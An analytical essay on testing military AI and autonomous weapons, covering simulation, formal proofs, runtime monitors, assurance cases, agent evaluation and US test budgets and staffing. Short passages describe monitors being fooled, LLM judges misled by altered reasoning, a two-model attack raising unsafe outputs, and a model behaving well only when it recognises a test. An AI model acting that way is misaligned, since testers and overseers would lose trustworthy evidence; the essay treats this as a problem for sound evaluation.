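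Autonomous dogfighting software from DARPA, the American military research agency, easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. DARPA then put the software in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers in simulation led the test pilots to switch it off, ending the test. Josh Wallin of CNAS described the episode at the launch of a report on testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

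The simulated contests could measure whether the software won, but not whether a pilot on board would let it continue. Wallin's account does not show that the manoeuvres were unsafe or would have failed in the air, and the testers could not find out because the pilots stopped early.

Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) recommends placing operators with developers early and making the software's choices easier to explain, because unfamiliar tactics can put off the people who must test and use it. It also urges the Pentagon to supply common, validated simulation tools, including models of terrain and threats, so that programmes don't each have to build their own. Testing could become more efficient if safety rules accounted for the lower risk to life when nobody is on board. An earlier CNAS paper recommends that test plans specify how far they will rely on simulation and how testers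 will validate it.

### Joining evidence from several sources

There are many steps between testing in a simulator and testing in a combat aircraft. The Department of Defense suggests moving autonomy software from a simulated aircraft to a small drone, then to a modified fighter and finally to the aircraft that will carry it in service. Testers may also combine real and simulated vehicles, so that one real drone can be tested alongside a hundred simulated ones.

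*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the approach with software that finds people and vehicles in drone video. It compares original footage with deliberately blurred copies, a cheap drone with one that carried a better camera, and scenes from video games with combat footage. A map of the software's errors showed that most missed or misplaced detections lay near the edge of the picture. An army could use that finding straight away, for instance by keeping a suspected target near the centre before acting.

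Seif and colleagues want testers to treat all such results as one body of evidence, but it is hard to decide how much each result should count. A thousand trials on blurred video are weaker evidence than a thousand in real fog, but nobody knows how much weaker. Statistical methods for combining sources exist in fields such as materials design, and Seif and colleagues call for work to adapt them to AI. They also warn that none of the usual stages of testing may fully match conditions in the field.

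### Proofs and limits during operation

In formal verification, engineers describe a system and a requirement mathematically, then prove that the system meets the requirement in every state the description allows. For example, they might prove that a drone's flight software never directs the drone across a boundary, whatever route it takes. The proof covers all of those states, which no number of test flights could do.

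However, the proof applies only to the description. If an enemy jams the satellite signal and the drone misjudges its position, it may cross the boundary even though its software follows the rule. Proofs also take more work for large systems, and many requirements are hard to state exactly. Engineers can define a boundary in coordinates, but they have no similarly exact definition of what a tank looks like under a net. The Department of Defense therefore treats formal methods as an addition to physical testing.

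Limits can apply the same idea while the system is operating, which is often called runtime assurance. A separate monitor checks each proposed action and blocks any that breaks a rule. The monitor can be simple enough to test thoroughly even when the model is not. If the drone's model wrongly proposed a strike on 1 percent of missions and the monitor caught 95 percent of those errors, wrong strikes would fall to 0.05 percent of missions. But if both depended on the same camera, a good decoy could fool both, and the monitor might catch almost none of the errors. A monitor that blocks too many correct actions also makes the drone useless, so testers have to measure how often this happens.

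### The assurance case

An assurance case brings this evidence together to support a claim about the system. It breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why particular evidence supports each. It also lists the doubts that could defeat the argument and answers them where possible.

For the drone, the main claim might be that its reports are reliable enough, in daylight and in summer, to justify sending a second drone for a closer look. That claim would depend on others about recognition, navigation and the operator's ability to read the display. Live trials could support the claim about recognition, a proof and some flights could support the one about navigation, and exercises with ordinary soldiers could support the one about the display. Someone would then ask what happens when the enemy puts out decoys. If the trials had included none, the writers would have to run more trials with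 decoys or exclude decoys from the claim.

The work takes time, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence is difficult to judge when parts of the argument rest on opinion. Richard and colleagues are most concerned about cases with clear claims and plenty of evidence but a poor argument connecting the two. In the winter exercise, the drone's supplier had a sound measurement of 96 percent accuracy but no argument that it applied in snow.

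### Agents and evidence that expires

Richard and colleagues examined this connection for AI agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, extracted the 240 testing practices mentioned earlier and looked for the assumptions behind each one. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions, which are listed below with the ways in which agents weaken them.

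| Assumption behind the test | What an agent may do |
|---|---|
| Testers can describe and sort possible behaviour in advance | Create new sequences of actions as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs | Choose for itself which sources to consult |
| Connections to other systems stay fixed | Gain tools or further agents after approval |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Carry an early variation through every later step |
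| Evidence holds until someone declares a change | Change through its memory, with no new software |
| The objective stays fixed | Reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Parts behave predictably when combined | Act on another agent's unpredictable output |
| A person can supervise it | Act too quickly, or on too many matters at once |

One of their hypothetical cases shows why it is hard to sort an agent's behaviour into categories for testing. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A standard method might class both as reassignments and test only one, although the second would leave the force exposed at its most vulnerable moment.

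Richard and colleagues conclude that published evidence cannot support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support. Three concern what the agent may do. Testers would show that the agent works in a stated role and setting, that they can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that a checker compares actions with serious consequences against explicit rules before the agent carries them out.

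Bad plans are hard to spot when an agent produces thousands of long records, so some developers use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. They think these judges are better for sorting cases for human review than for certifying a system.

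Three more claims concern change over time. To support them, testers would have to distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs; trace the cause of the change and decide whether it was a sensible response to events; and show that corrections reach every part of the system quickly enough for the mission. They would have to measure ordinary variation by running the same task many times with the same software, tools and starting memory, because a single successful demonstration gives almost no information about it.

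The last four apply to groups of agents. Testers would measure how the group differs from its members, observe the messages between members, trace failures to their source, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. Results for the members alone can be misleading. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone.

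They make no claims about human supervision. To show that people can supervise an agent, researchers need to run experiments with operators, and for those they first need a measured baseline of the agent's own behaviour.

Even sound evidence that a system is reliable may become outdated. In another hypothetical case, an agent keeps track of ships and aircraft for a naval force and passes this picture from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences, which it doesn't distinguish from observations. As those inferences accumulate, the agent's behaviour may change, but the usual rules don't require a new test. The navy could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, periodically give it and the deployed agent the same inputs, and compare their answers. It could also set conditions under which approval lapses and name someone responsible for enforcing them. Nobody has yet established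 how large a change should trigger a new test.

Many of the methods behind the ten claims exist only in early research papers, and none has yet been shown to work in military command, so the claims are best read as a plan for gathering evidence.

If a model could tell tests from real use and behaved well whenever it recognised a test, 299 clean trials would show only how it behaves in tests, and more trials of the same kind would not help. Testers would have to make trials indistinguishable from ordinary work, or watch for differences in its behaviour after the system entered service. Withholding the test data from developers would not solve this, because the model could recognise the setting without having seen the examples.

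### Can any amount of testing be enough?

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons can use these difficulties to make a powerful argument that a larger test budget would not show how a weapon will behave in a future war. Suppose a society would tolerate no more than one unlawful killing in 100,000 attacks. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 300,000 attacks without an unlawful killing, which would cost $15 billion at the invented price. They could not use real civilians, so the trials would leave out the people the standard is meant to protect. They also could not reproduce a future enemy or validate a simulation of a war that had not happened. Any retraining after the trials would change the weapon that had been tested. Combat would provide more realistic evidence, but only after people had borne the risk.

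Armies can accept a missile after far fewer than 300,000 test firings because engineers understand its physics well enough to predict how it will behave between tested conditions. The Department of Defense acknowledges that machine learning components may have no underlying model that allows such predictions. Armies cannot test soldiers in every situation either, but they can trust soldiers on the other grounds that Roff and Danks described.

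A better reply is to narrow the claim. A ship's defensive gun, for example, might fire only at fast objects approaching over open water, within a fixed sector, for the few minutes when the crew switches it on. Testers can launch target drones at it in varied weather. They can also prove properties of the rules that restrict its sector and the speed of its targets, and test the sensors those rules depend on. A few hundred trials might support a useful claim about the gun under those conditions. No comparable programme could show that a weapon will distinguish fighters from civilians in any city it enters.

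In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) also prefers rigorous testing and governance to outright bans. Experience with self-driving cars suggests to Cummings that real-world trials are essential for finding hidden faults, and that relying on simulation alone could be catastrophic. Cummings therefore wants governments to invest in physical test ranges and shared evaluation methods. Cummings still considers generative and agentic AI highly unsuitable for weapons.

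The narrow reply depends on keeping the weapon within its operating limits. Richard and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars can describe roads, speeds and weather in advance, whereas military operations are harder to describe this way and face an opponent who wants to disrupt them. An enemy might send a decoy that fits the gun's rules, or a commander under attack might use the gun near a busy harbour. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for weapons that search widely for human targets and adapt as they operate, and much weaker for weapons whose limits a crew can understand and enforce.

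## Whether testing is short of money, and how to tell

Even a narrow claim about a weapon costs money to support. People who say that testing is under-resourced can mean at least four things:

- Testing receives a small share of development spending.
- Testing receives less money than the required evidence costs.
- Armed forces have too few testers, ranges, targets or test data.
- Governments fund too little research on how to test AI.

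These shortages need different remedies. An army that doubles its test budget cannot run more trials this year if other programmes have already booked every suitable range.

### What a ratio can and cannot show

Critics often compare spending on testing with spending on development. Suppose three programmes each pay $50,000 per trial, the invented price used earlier, and want 95 percent confidence from a test with no failures.

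| Programme | Development | Testing | Testing as a share of development | Failure rate to rule out | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large scout drone | $1 billion | $20 million | 2% | 1% | $15 million |
| Small scout drone | $40 million | $10 million | 25% | 1% | $15 million |
| Armed drone | $1 billion | $20 million | 2% | 0.1% | $150 million |

The large scout drone has a low ratio and enough money for testing. The small scout drone has a ratio more than ten times as high and is $5 million short, because trials cost the same regardless of what the drone cost to develop. The armed drone has the same budget as the large scout drone but is $130 million short, because its army wants much stronger assurance.

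Even with enough money, testers of the large scout drone could lack range time or a suitable test method. If the only range with snow and jamming equipment could host 60 of the drone's trials a year, the 299 trials would take five years. If the developers added an AI agent to plan the drone's missions, testers might have enough money and range time but no accepted method for testing the agent.

A ratio can also fall even when nobody has cut testing. If the large scout drone ran over budget and cost $2 billion to develop, its ratio would halve. Ratios are more useful as a warning when analysts calculate them the same way over several years. If testing's share falls while the systems become harder to test, analysts have reason to look for a shortage.

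### The operational test office's share

The operational test office's budget is the easiest American test budget to find. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists it beside the total for research, development, test and evaluation.

| | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, development, test and evaluation | $143.3 billion | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion |
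| Operational test office | $348.7 million | $336.1 million | $112.4 million |
| Office's share | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The fiscal 2026 total is well above the $145.7 billion Congress authorised in its annual defence act because it includes $65.5 billion in one-time money from a separate law. The 2027 request includes another $124.9 billion of this kind. Without the one-time money, the office's share would be 0.23 percent in 2026 and 0.05 percent in 2027, so most of the fall remains.

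The administration asked for two-thirds less money for the office than in the year before. The request followed a reorganisation and staff cuts, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed $127.4 million in its draft spending bill, $15 million more than the administration wanted but less than half the 2026 figure. The totals alone don't show how much of the work would stop and how much other offices would take over.

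These numbers are good evidence that the government planned to spend much less on the independent office that oversees operational tests, but weak evidence about spending on the tests themselves, because major programmes pay for their own. The office could shrink or grow without any change in how much is spent on testing.

Other test money is spread across the budget. HigherGov, a company that republishes government budget data, lists fiscal 2026 requests of $63.6 million for the Army's *Support of Operational Testing*, $30.9 million for the Navy's *Operational Test and Evaluation Capability* and $13.9 million for the Air Force's *Initial Operational Test & Evaluation*. It also lists $1,645.8 million for *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology*, a programme that develops test technology for all kinds of weapons.

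Adding these four requests to the office's budget raises testing's share of the 2026 total from 0.16 percent to about 1 percent. This calculation mixes requests with later figures and omits the tests that programmes and contractors pay for, but it shows that the choice of budget lines can change the result sixfold. The smaller percentage therefore understates the share that America spends on testing. Even the larger one does not prove that testing is adequate, because it does not show what the money bought.

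### The request for autonomous warfare

In the same budget, the administration requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops, tests and fields uncrewed systems. This request, for fiscal 2027, was about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG had in fiscal 2026, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). Only about $1 billion of it was in the ordinary annual budget. The administration sought the rest through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget laws by a simple majority.

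Congress did not go along with most of this. The House committee's bill contained $1 billion for DAWG (Traders Union, *House Appropriations Committee releases FY27 defense spending bill*). The committee approved it by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). By August, three of the four congressional defence committees had published their versions of the budget, and none had acted on the request for one-time money. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) listed DAWG's $54.6 billion as the largest amount at risk in a group of defence-wide accounts.

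In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators objected to paying for core defence needs with one-time money. They moved nearly $69 billion of this spending into the annual budget, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. About $50 billion of that was for munitions contracts and the Golden Dome missile defence programme. Even if the remaining $19 billion or so had all gone to DAWG, it could not have covered most of DAWG's request.

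Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that in late November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence spending bill, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. Congress had still not settled the annual budget. Describing the $55 billion for autonomous warfare in fiscal 2027 as US spending therefore treats a request as if Congress had granted it.

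The $112.4 million requested for the operational test office is 0.2 percent of DAWG's full request. The House committee's $127.4 million for the office is about 13 percent of the $1 billion in its bill for DAWG. The second percentage is about 60 times the first, although the office's budget differs by only $15 million. Neither percentage measures how well DAWG's systems would be tested, because DAWG's own money is also meant to pay for testing.

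The years don't match either. DAWG would have had up to five years to commit the reconciliation money, so spreading the whole $54.6 billion evenly would give about $11 billion a year. The department can also be slow to commit one-time money. The Senate committee complained that almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the department had committed only half the money from it.

### What the required evidence would cost

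A shortage in the second sense is harder to measure but is a better guide to whether soldiers will have the evidence they need. To measure it, analysts would have to know what claim a programme must support, what the tests would cost and how much money its managers have set aside for them.

Suppose DAWG received its full request and bought 50 kinds of system, each needing a $15 million test. The tests would cost $750 million, or 1.4 percent of the request. If software updates meant that each system needed ten such tests over its life, the cost would rise to $7.5 billion, or 14 percent. Either percentage could be right, depending on how many kinds of system DAWG bought, how often they changed and how much earlier evidence testers could reuse.

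The rules for these weapons may change too. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked whether the rules were keeping pace with DAWG's growth. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, replied that its directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. If a new directive required different evidence, the cost of meeting it would change.

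Some AI programmes may have few requirements to meet. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

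A programme with no requirement for evidence may look fully funded, because there is nothing to measure its test budget against. Before the winter exercise, an auditor who compared the army's test budget with the drone's contract would have found no shortage, because nobody had asked for tests in snow.

GAO's survey shows that such gaps exist, but not how common they are, because ten selected projects cannot represent the hundreds in the department. The principles also cover more than testing, and a project might have a strict accuracy requirement that its staff did not connect with responsible AI.

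In other cases, officials identified a need but the funding ended anyway. The Missile Defense Agency was developing a detailed simulation of the whole American missile defence system, but its funding ended in fiscal 2024, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources* by DOT&E, the operational test office. DOT&E still thinks the agency needs the simulation, because safety and cost limit what live tests can show about defending against several kinds of missile at once. This is clearer evidence of underfunding than any percentage, although it concerns missile defence more than AI.

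### Testers, ranges and targets

The evidence for the third kind of shortage is stronger. DOT&E asks for more airspace, better instruments and more realistic stand-ins for enemy equipment. It wants ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate safely together, with dedicated radio frequencies and instruments that record the systems' effect on a mission. For ground targets, it wants movable dummy vehicles with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys. Without such targets, an army would struggle to recreate the netting and inflatable decoys that defeated the drone in winter.

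Simulation has not closed these gaps. DOT&E reports that potential enemies are developing weapons faster than American testers can build validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated for operational tests. The office wants a simulated range where testers can run the real software and hardware of autonomous systems.

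Money can take years to relieve a shortage of this kind. In fiscal 2025 the Missile Defense Agency received $530 million towards replacing two ageing ships that track missile tests, more than the operational test office's whole budget for the year. The agency doesn't expect the new ships to be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031. A programme that needed them for a test could not have made them arrive sooner with extra money in 2026.

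The office has an interest in asking for more test equipment, and it gives neither a total price nor an order of priority. Much of its list concerns hypersonic missiles, lasers, submarines and satellites, so the list is better evidence of a general shortage of test facilities than of one specific to AI. But autonomous aircraft and boats need many of the same ranges and targets, and their test programs will have to compete for them with those of the other weapons.

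The shortage of people is harder to measure. DOT&E wants more testers who can integrate software and analyse the large amounts of data needed to measure how AI performs. After recent cuts, it plans to study which skills the department's remaining testers have and lack. GAO also asked the department to define and identify its AI workforce. The department replied in 2024 that it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and would need more money to finish the work. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further update.

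According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI use cases (particular jobs for which it uses AI) in February. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office responsible for AI across the department had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI.

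The division has three people for 378 use cases, or 126 each. If all ten posts were filled, each person would have about 38. The staff don't test every system themselves, since the armed services and agencies do most of that work. But officials said the division was supposed to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, so the vacancies probably make it harder for the division to give the services advice and common methods.

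The vacancies may not come from a lack of money. The department had already authorised the posts, and they could be empty because of hiring limits, low pay, a lack of qualified applicants or a change of priorities. The figure shows a shortage of staff, but a larger budget would help only if a lack of money kept the posts empty.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council through which different parts of the department coordinate on responsible AI also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities. Regular meetings cost very little. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they met during the gap. GAO recommended that the department define the council's duties and how often it should meet, and that it address its staffing needs, and the department agreed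 to both recommendations.

### Research on how to test AI

The best-known public search of the American defence budget for research on trust is *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), which covers fiscal 2020. It examines the documents in which the armed services and DARPA justify their research budgets to Congress, and looks at basic, applied and advanced research, which comes before the development of particular weapons.

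The documents divide the work into programmes, projects and smaller parts that the researchers called components. They searched 2,312 component descriptions for autonomy terms such as "unmanned" and "swarm", and AI terms such as "machine learning" and "object recognition". They classified 789 components as related to autonomy and 287 as related to AI, with 198 in both groups. The word "trust" appeared in the descriptions of only 18 autonomy components (2.3 percent) and 11 AI components (3.8 percent).

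These percentages are shares of components, not of money. A component counts once whether it costs $500,000 or $50 million, and a single sentence about trust counts as much as a whole study of it. A search for "trust" could miss a project that measured when operators wrongly followed a machine's advice, if its managers described the work as research on human error. It could also include a project on trust between computers in a network, which has nothing to do with soldiers. The researchers warned that programme managers may also have added fashionable terms to descriptions of work that had little to do with AI.

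Even the cost of AI research as a whole was uncertain. Counting only the AI components, the team's figures for the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA add up to about $5.9 billion for fiscal 2018 to 2020. The team's maximum estimate, which includes whole programmes and projects that matched the search terms, is about $11.6 billion.

Konaev and colleagues therefore gave no dollar figure for research on human-machine teams or AI safety. They also read the programme descriptions and judged that both trust and safety received too little attention. Specialists they consulted, including some in the department, largely agreed. That judgement is better evidence than the word count, but it concerns early research in one year and cannot show whether a weapons programme in 2026 has enough money for trials.

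Budget labels can mislead in the same way as keywords. Three Army research programmes with "artificial intelligence" in their names received a total of $68.2 million in fiscal 2026, and the Department of War requested nothing for any of them in 2027. The Army may have stopped the research or moved it into programmes with other names, in the same year that the department set out to become an "AI first" force. A keyword search could count either as the end of $68.2 million of AI research.

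The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that about 2 percent of benchmarks concern defence. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. This suggests that armed forces can rarely use a public benchmark to learn how a model will perform on a military task. It is weaker evidence about funding, because one good military benchmark may be more useful than 20 poor ones, and armed forces may keep theirs secret so that developers can't train on them.

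The large request for test technology complicates the claim that governments neglect this research. If HigherGov's figure is right, the department wanted nearly five times as much for that programme in fiscal 2026 as the operational test office received. But the programme covers all weapons, and better instruments for tracking a missile would not help testers judge an agent whose memory changes between missions. Many of the methods Richard and colleagues propose for agents exist only in early papers, which is the clearest evidence that research on AI testing has fallen behind. More money might speed up that research, but nobody can say how much it would take, because researchers don't yet know how to solve the problems.

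### Testing inside programmes and contracts

An official could answer the critics that most spending on testing isn't labelled as testing. A contractor tests each version of a drone's software and includes the cost in its price. The programme manager pays for trials from the development budget, and soldiers on an exercise may produce useful test data while their fuel and wages come from another account. On this view, the visible budget lines are a small part of the total, and critics see a shortage because they count only those lines.

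Arguments that rely only on the visible budget lines fail against this objection. But the objection does not show that testing is adequate, because the hidden spending could be large or small, and some of it would not produce evidence that an army should accept. For example, a contractor's engineers may repeat a flight until the software works, which is a sensible way to find faults but a poor way to measure how often the software fails.

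Outsiders can't tell from public documents whether testing is short of money. Congress's 2017 order to collect consistent data on test costs concerned major programmes, and spending on AI is also hard to trace. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that GAO reviewed nine of the department's AI strategies and plans and found that they lacked full descriptions of resources and investments. Classified programmes account for $58.7 billion, or 17 percent, of the fiscal 2027 research request, and some of that money presumably pays for tests that outsiders can't see.

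Neither side can produce a total, so neither can prove its case for the whole department. But it is reasonable to expect the people who want to field a particular weapon to show what evidence they have and what it cost, since they have access to the contracts and test records, which their critics usually don't.

### What a sound accounting would need

A useful account would start with individual programmes. For each one, officials would record the claim that the tests must support, the conditions under which it must hold, and the level of confidence required. They would estimate the cost of gathering the missing evidence, list what each funder had spent, and count the trials that independent testers accepted. They would also record why any planned trial did not take place, since a lack of money, a fully booked test range and an unfinished drone need different responses.

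Suppose the scout drone needs 299 trials without a failure, at a cost of about $15 million. The contractor has flown 120 successful trials for $6 million and the army another 100 for $5 million. Together they have spent $11 million, nearly three-quarters of the expected cost. But the testers accept only 40 of the contractor's trials, because its engineers adjusted the software during the others.

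The army therefore has 140 usable trials, fewer than half of those it needs, and the drone could still plausibly fail on 2.1 percent of missions. The remaining 159 trials would cost about $8 million. If the programme has only $3 million left, it is $5 million short, but if it has the full $8 million and no range time, it lacks a range rather than money. If the contractor has replaced the recognition model since the trials, the army may need to repeat many of them, and the shortage will be larger than the account suggests.

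Analysts would need to add up such accounts carefully. The contract price already includes the contractor's testing, so adding that testing to the programme's budget would count it twice. Programmes that share a range would need a common rule for dividing its running costs. Officials would have to report separately the money requested, the money Congress provided and the money spent. For classified programmes, an auditor with access could publish combined totals without naming the weapons.

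All of these budget figures are American, and the ratios would mean even less in a country that imports its weapons. A state that buys a finished drone abroad may spend nothing on development, so there is no development budget to compare with its testing budget. It may also need fewer trials than the country that built the drone, if the seller shares its results. But if the seller tested the drone only in summer and the buyer expects to use it in snow, the buyer still has to pay for winter trials or do without evidence of how the drone performs in snow.

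## Why defence programmes spend little on testing

An army that skips winter trials for a drone saves money immediately. The drone may fail in snow only years later, when the officials responsible have moved to other jobs. Several features of defence budgets and careers encourage armies to skip testing in this way. Auditors have documented some of them, and others probably matter but are hard to measure.

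Testing was underfunded before the current interest in AI. Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapons buying, said that problems with buying and testing weapons "have persisted through numerous administrations over the past 35 years", according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). In 2017 the acting head of the operational test office expected the Pentagon's operational test workforce to shrink by 42 percent between 2010 and 2020, Inside Defense reported.

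### Testing comes last

The most realistic tests happen near the end of development, when a programme has spent most of its money. Suppose the drone's managers plan to spend $80 million on development and $20 million on trials, enough for 400 trials at the earlier price of $50,000 each. If development ends up costing $92 million and the total cannot rise above $100 million, only $8 million remains, enough for 160 trials.

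A 15 percent overrun in development has cut testing by 60 percent, from 400 trials to 160. After 400 trials without a failure, testers could have been 95 percent confident that the drone's failure rate was at most about 0.7 percent. After 160, the figure is 1.9 percent, so they can no longer show with the same confidence that the drone meets a 1 percent limit, even if it never fails in a trial.

Defence programmes overrun, and tests reveal it late. GAO reported in December 2025 that weapons programmes regularly start from unrealistic business cases, which include optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests. When the tests expose faults, costs rise and schedules slip. *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, published by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues that an over-complex design and an unrealistic budget and schedule pushed the F-35 fighter into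 operational testing before it was ready. The aircraft had 871 unresolved deficiencies in 2020.

None of this evidence shows how often managers cover an overrun by cancelling trials. They may instead ask Congress for more money or buy fewer aircraft. Late testing probably leaves less money for trials, but the overruns are much better documented than the cancelled trials.

Congress could protect test money by putting it in an account that managers may spend only on testing unless the independent testers consent to another use. But a manager who knew of a fault in a drone, and had no other money to repair it, would then have to pay for trials that everyone expected the drone to fail. To avoid this, the testers could release money for the repair on condition that the manager replaced the money before the drone entered service.

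GAO would prefer testing to start earlier. It made 13 recommendations for the Pentagon and the armed services to involve testers when they first plan a purchase, test in repeated short rounds and collect users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, about the Navy's agreements with users, according to a GAO presentation. By August 2026 the Pentagon had not addressed any of the 13, according to a letter to the Secretary of Defense from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which Representative Donald Norcross also signed.

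The Stimson Center objects to draft Pentagon rules that would place operational testers in the offices that develop weapons, because testers who help to shape a weapon acquire a stake in its success. This is a good reason to keep the final judgement separate, but operational testers could still advise from the first year if a different team ran the last trials.

### Who loses from a bad result

A failed test immediately delays a programme's production and gives Congress a reason to cut its budget. The soldiers who would benefit from finding the fault have no say in the testing, and the manager who pays for the test may have left before they use the weapon. Managers therefore have a reason to test less, or less harshly, even when they have enough money.

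The best-known evidence comes from the 1980s. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who supervised weapons tests, ordered the Army to fire Soviet weapons at a Bradley armoured vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition. The night before the test, soldiers replaced the ammunition with cans of water. Senator David Pryor, who proposed an independent test office, said it would prevent "the students from writing their own exam". In its first year, the new office reported that the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was not operationally effective, and the Secretary of Defense cancelled the programme.

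The cases recounted by the Stimson Center show that people in a programme have weakened a test and that an honest result can end a programme. They do not show how common such behaviour is. They also concern armour and guns, so they are relevant to AI only to the extent that the incentives are similar.

Independent testers are the usual remedy, and publicity makes programmes more likely to act on their findings. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying in the Biden administration, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he doubted the Air Force's own test organisation had the clout to get faults fixed. He thought the operational test office did, because Congress and the press read its annual report. He was speaking after the Pentagon had decided to shrink the office (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, 2025).

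### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to stop any work that the law did not require or that others already did. The Department of Defense issued the order as *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum that limited the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel. Hegseth put its senior civilian leaders on leave, gave officials seven days to send dismissal notices and ended the office's contractor support within the same week.

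Hegseth's stated reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The saving given in the memorandum was more than $300 million a year, but the budget figures do not show a saving of that size. The office's funding hardly fell in fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 is about $236 million below the 2025 figure. The department would save even less if the armed services had to take over some of the work.

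There was a reasonable case for a smaller office. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office added value but was "burdensome", and that scaling back its expanded scope might make sense. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, agreed that it did many things the law did not list, such as promoting new test technology, but said the services lacked the people to do that themselves. He expected the reduced office to fail at its mission.

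Some critics suspected another motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported that unnamed sources linked the decision partly to the office's plans to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile defence programme. "No testers, no failures," Zacharias said. If the sources are right, this is a clear modern case of officials avoiding bad news, but they are anonymous and their account differs from Hegseth's explanation. In August 2026 Warren and Norcross were still asking for the analysis behind the order. Their letter also said that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, had taken part in the internal review.

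### What GAO found a year later

GAO examined the results between January and June 2026 and found that the number of programmes on the office's oversight list had fallen from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cuts do not explain the whole fall. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) and Military Times (2026) report that some programmes had finished testing, others had ended or merged, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight.

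The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. They also had less office space secure enough for classified work. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings. GAO did not identify any such weapon, but a year is a short time for such a fault to come to light.

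Published figures for the size of the office disagree.

| What the figure counts | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts, from GAO's briefing | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 |
| Civilian posts, from adding up GAO's table of the office's divisions | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Staff, from press reports in May 2025 | 94, of whom 82 were civilians | 46 |

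Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a figure of 94, which counts staff, including military personnel, so it need not match a count of civilian posts. The gap between 126 and 89 is harder to explain, because both are meant to be authorised civilian posts. The table's total for June 2025 matches Hegseth's limit for the whole office, so its later columns are probably complete and its May column probably omits 37 posts. The table follows the office's new structure, and the missing posts may have belonged to the two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. This explanation is inferred from the labels, and administrative posts could also account for the difference.

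By January 2026 the office had lost 64 percent of its civilian posts if it started with 126, or 49 percent if it started with 89. The Pentagon's designated research laboratories lost 14 percent of their staff in the wider federal cuts (DefenseScoop, 2026). Either figure for the office is far higher, so general pressure to shrink the government cannot explain most of its loss.

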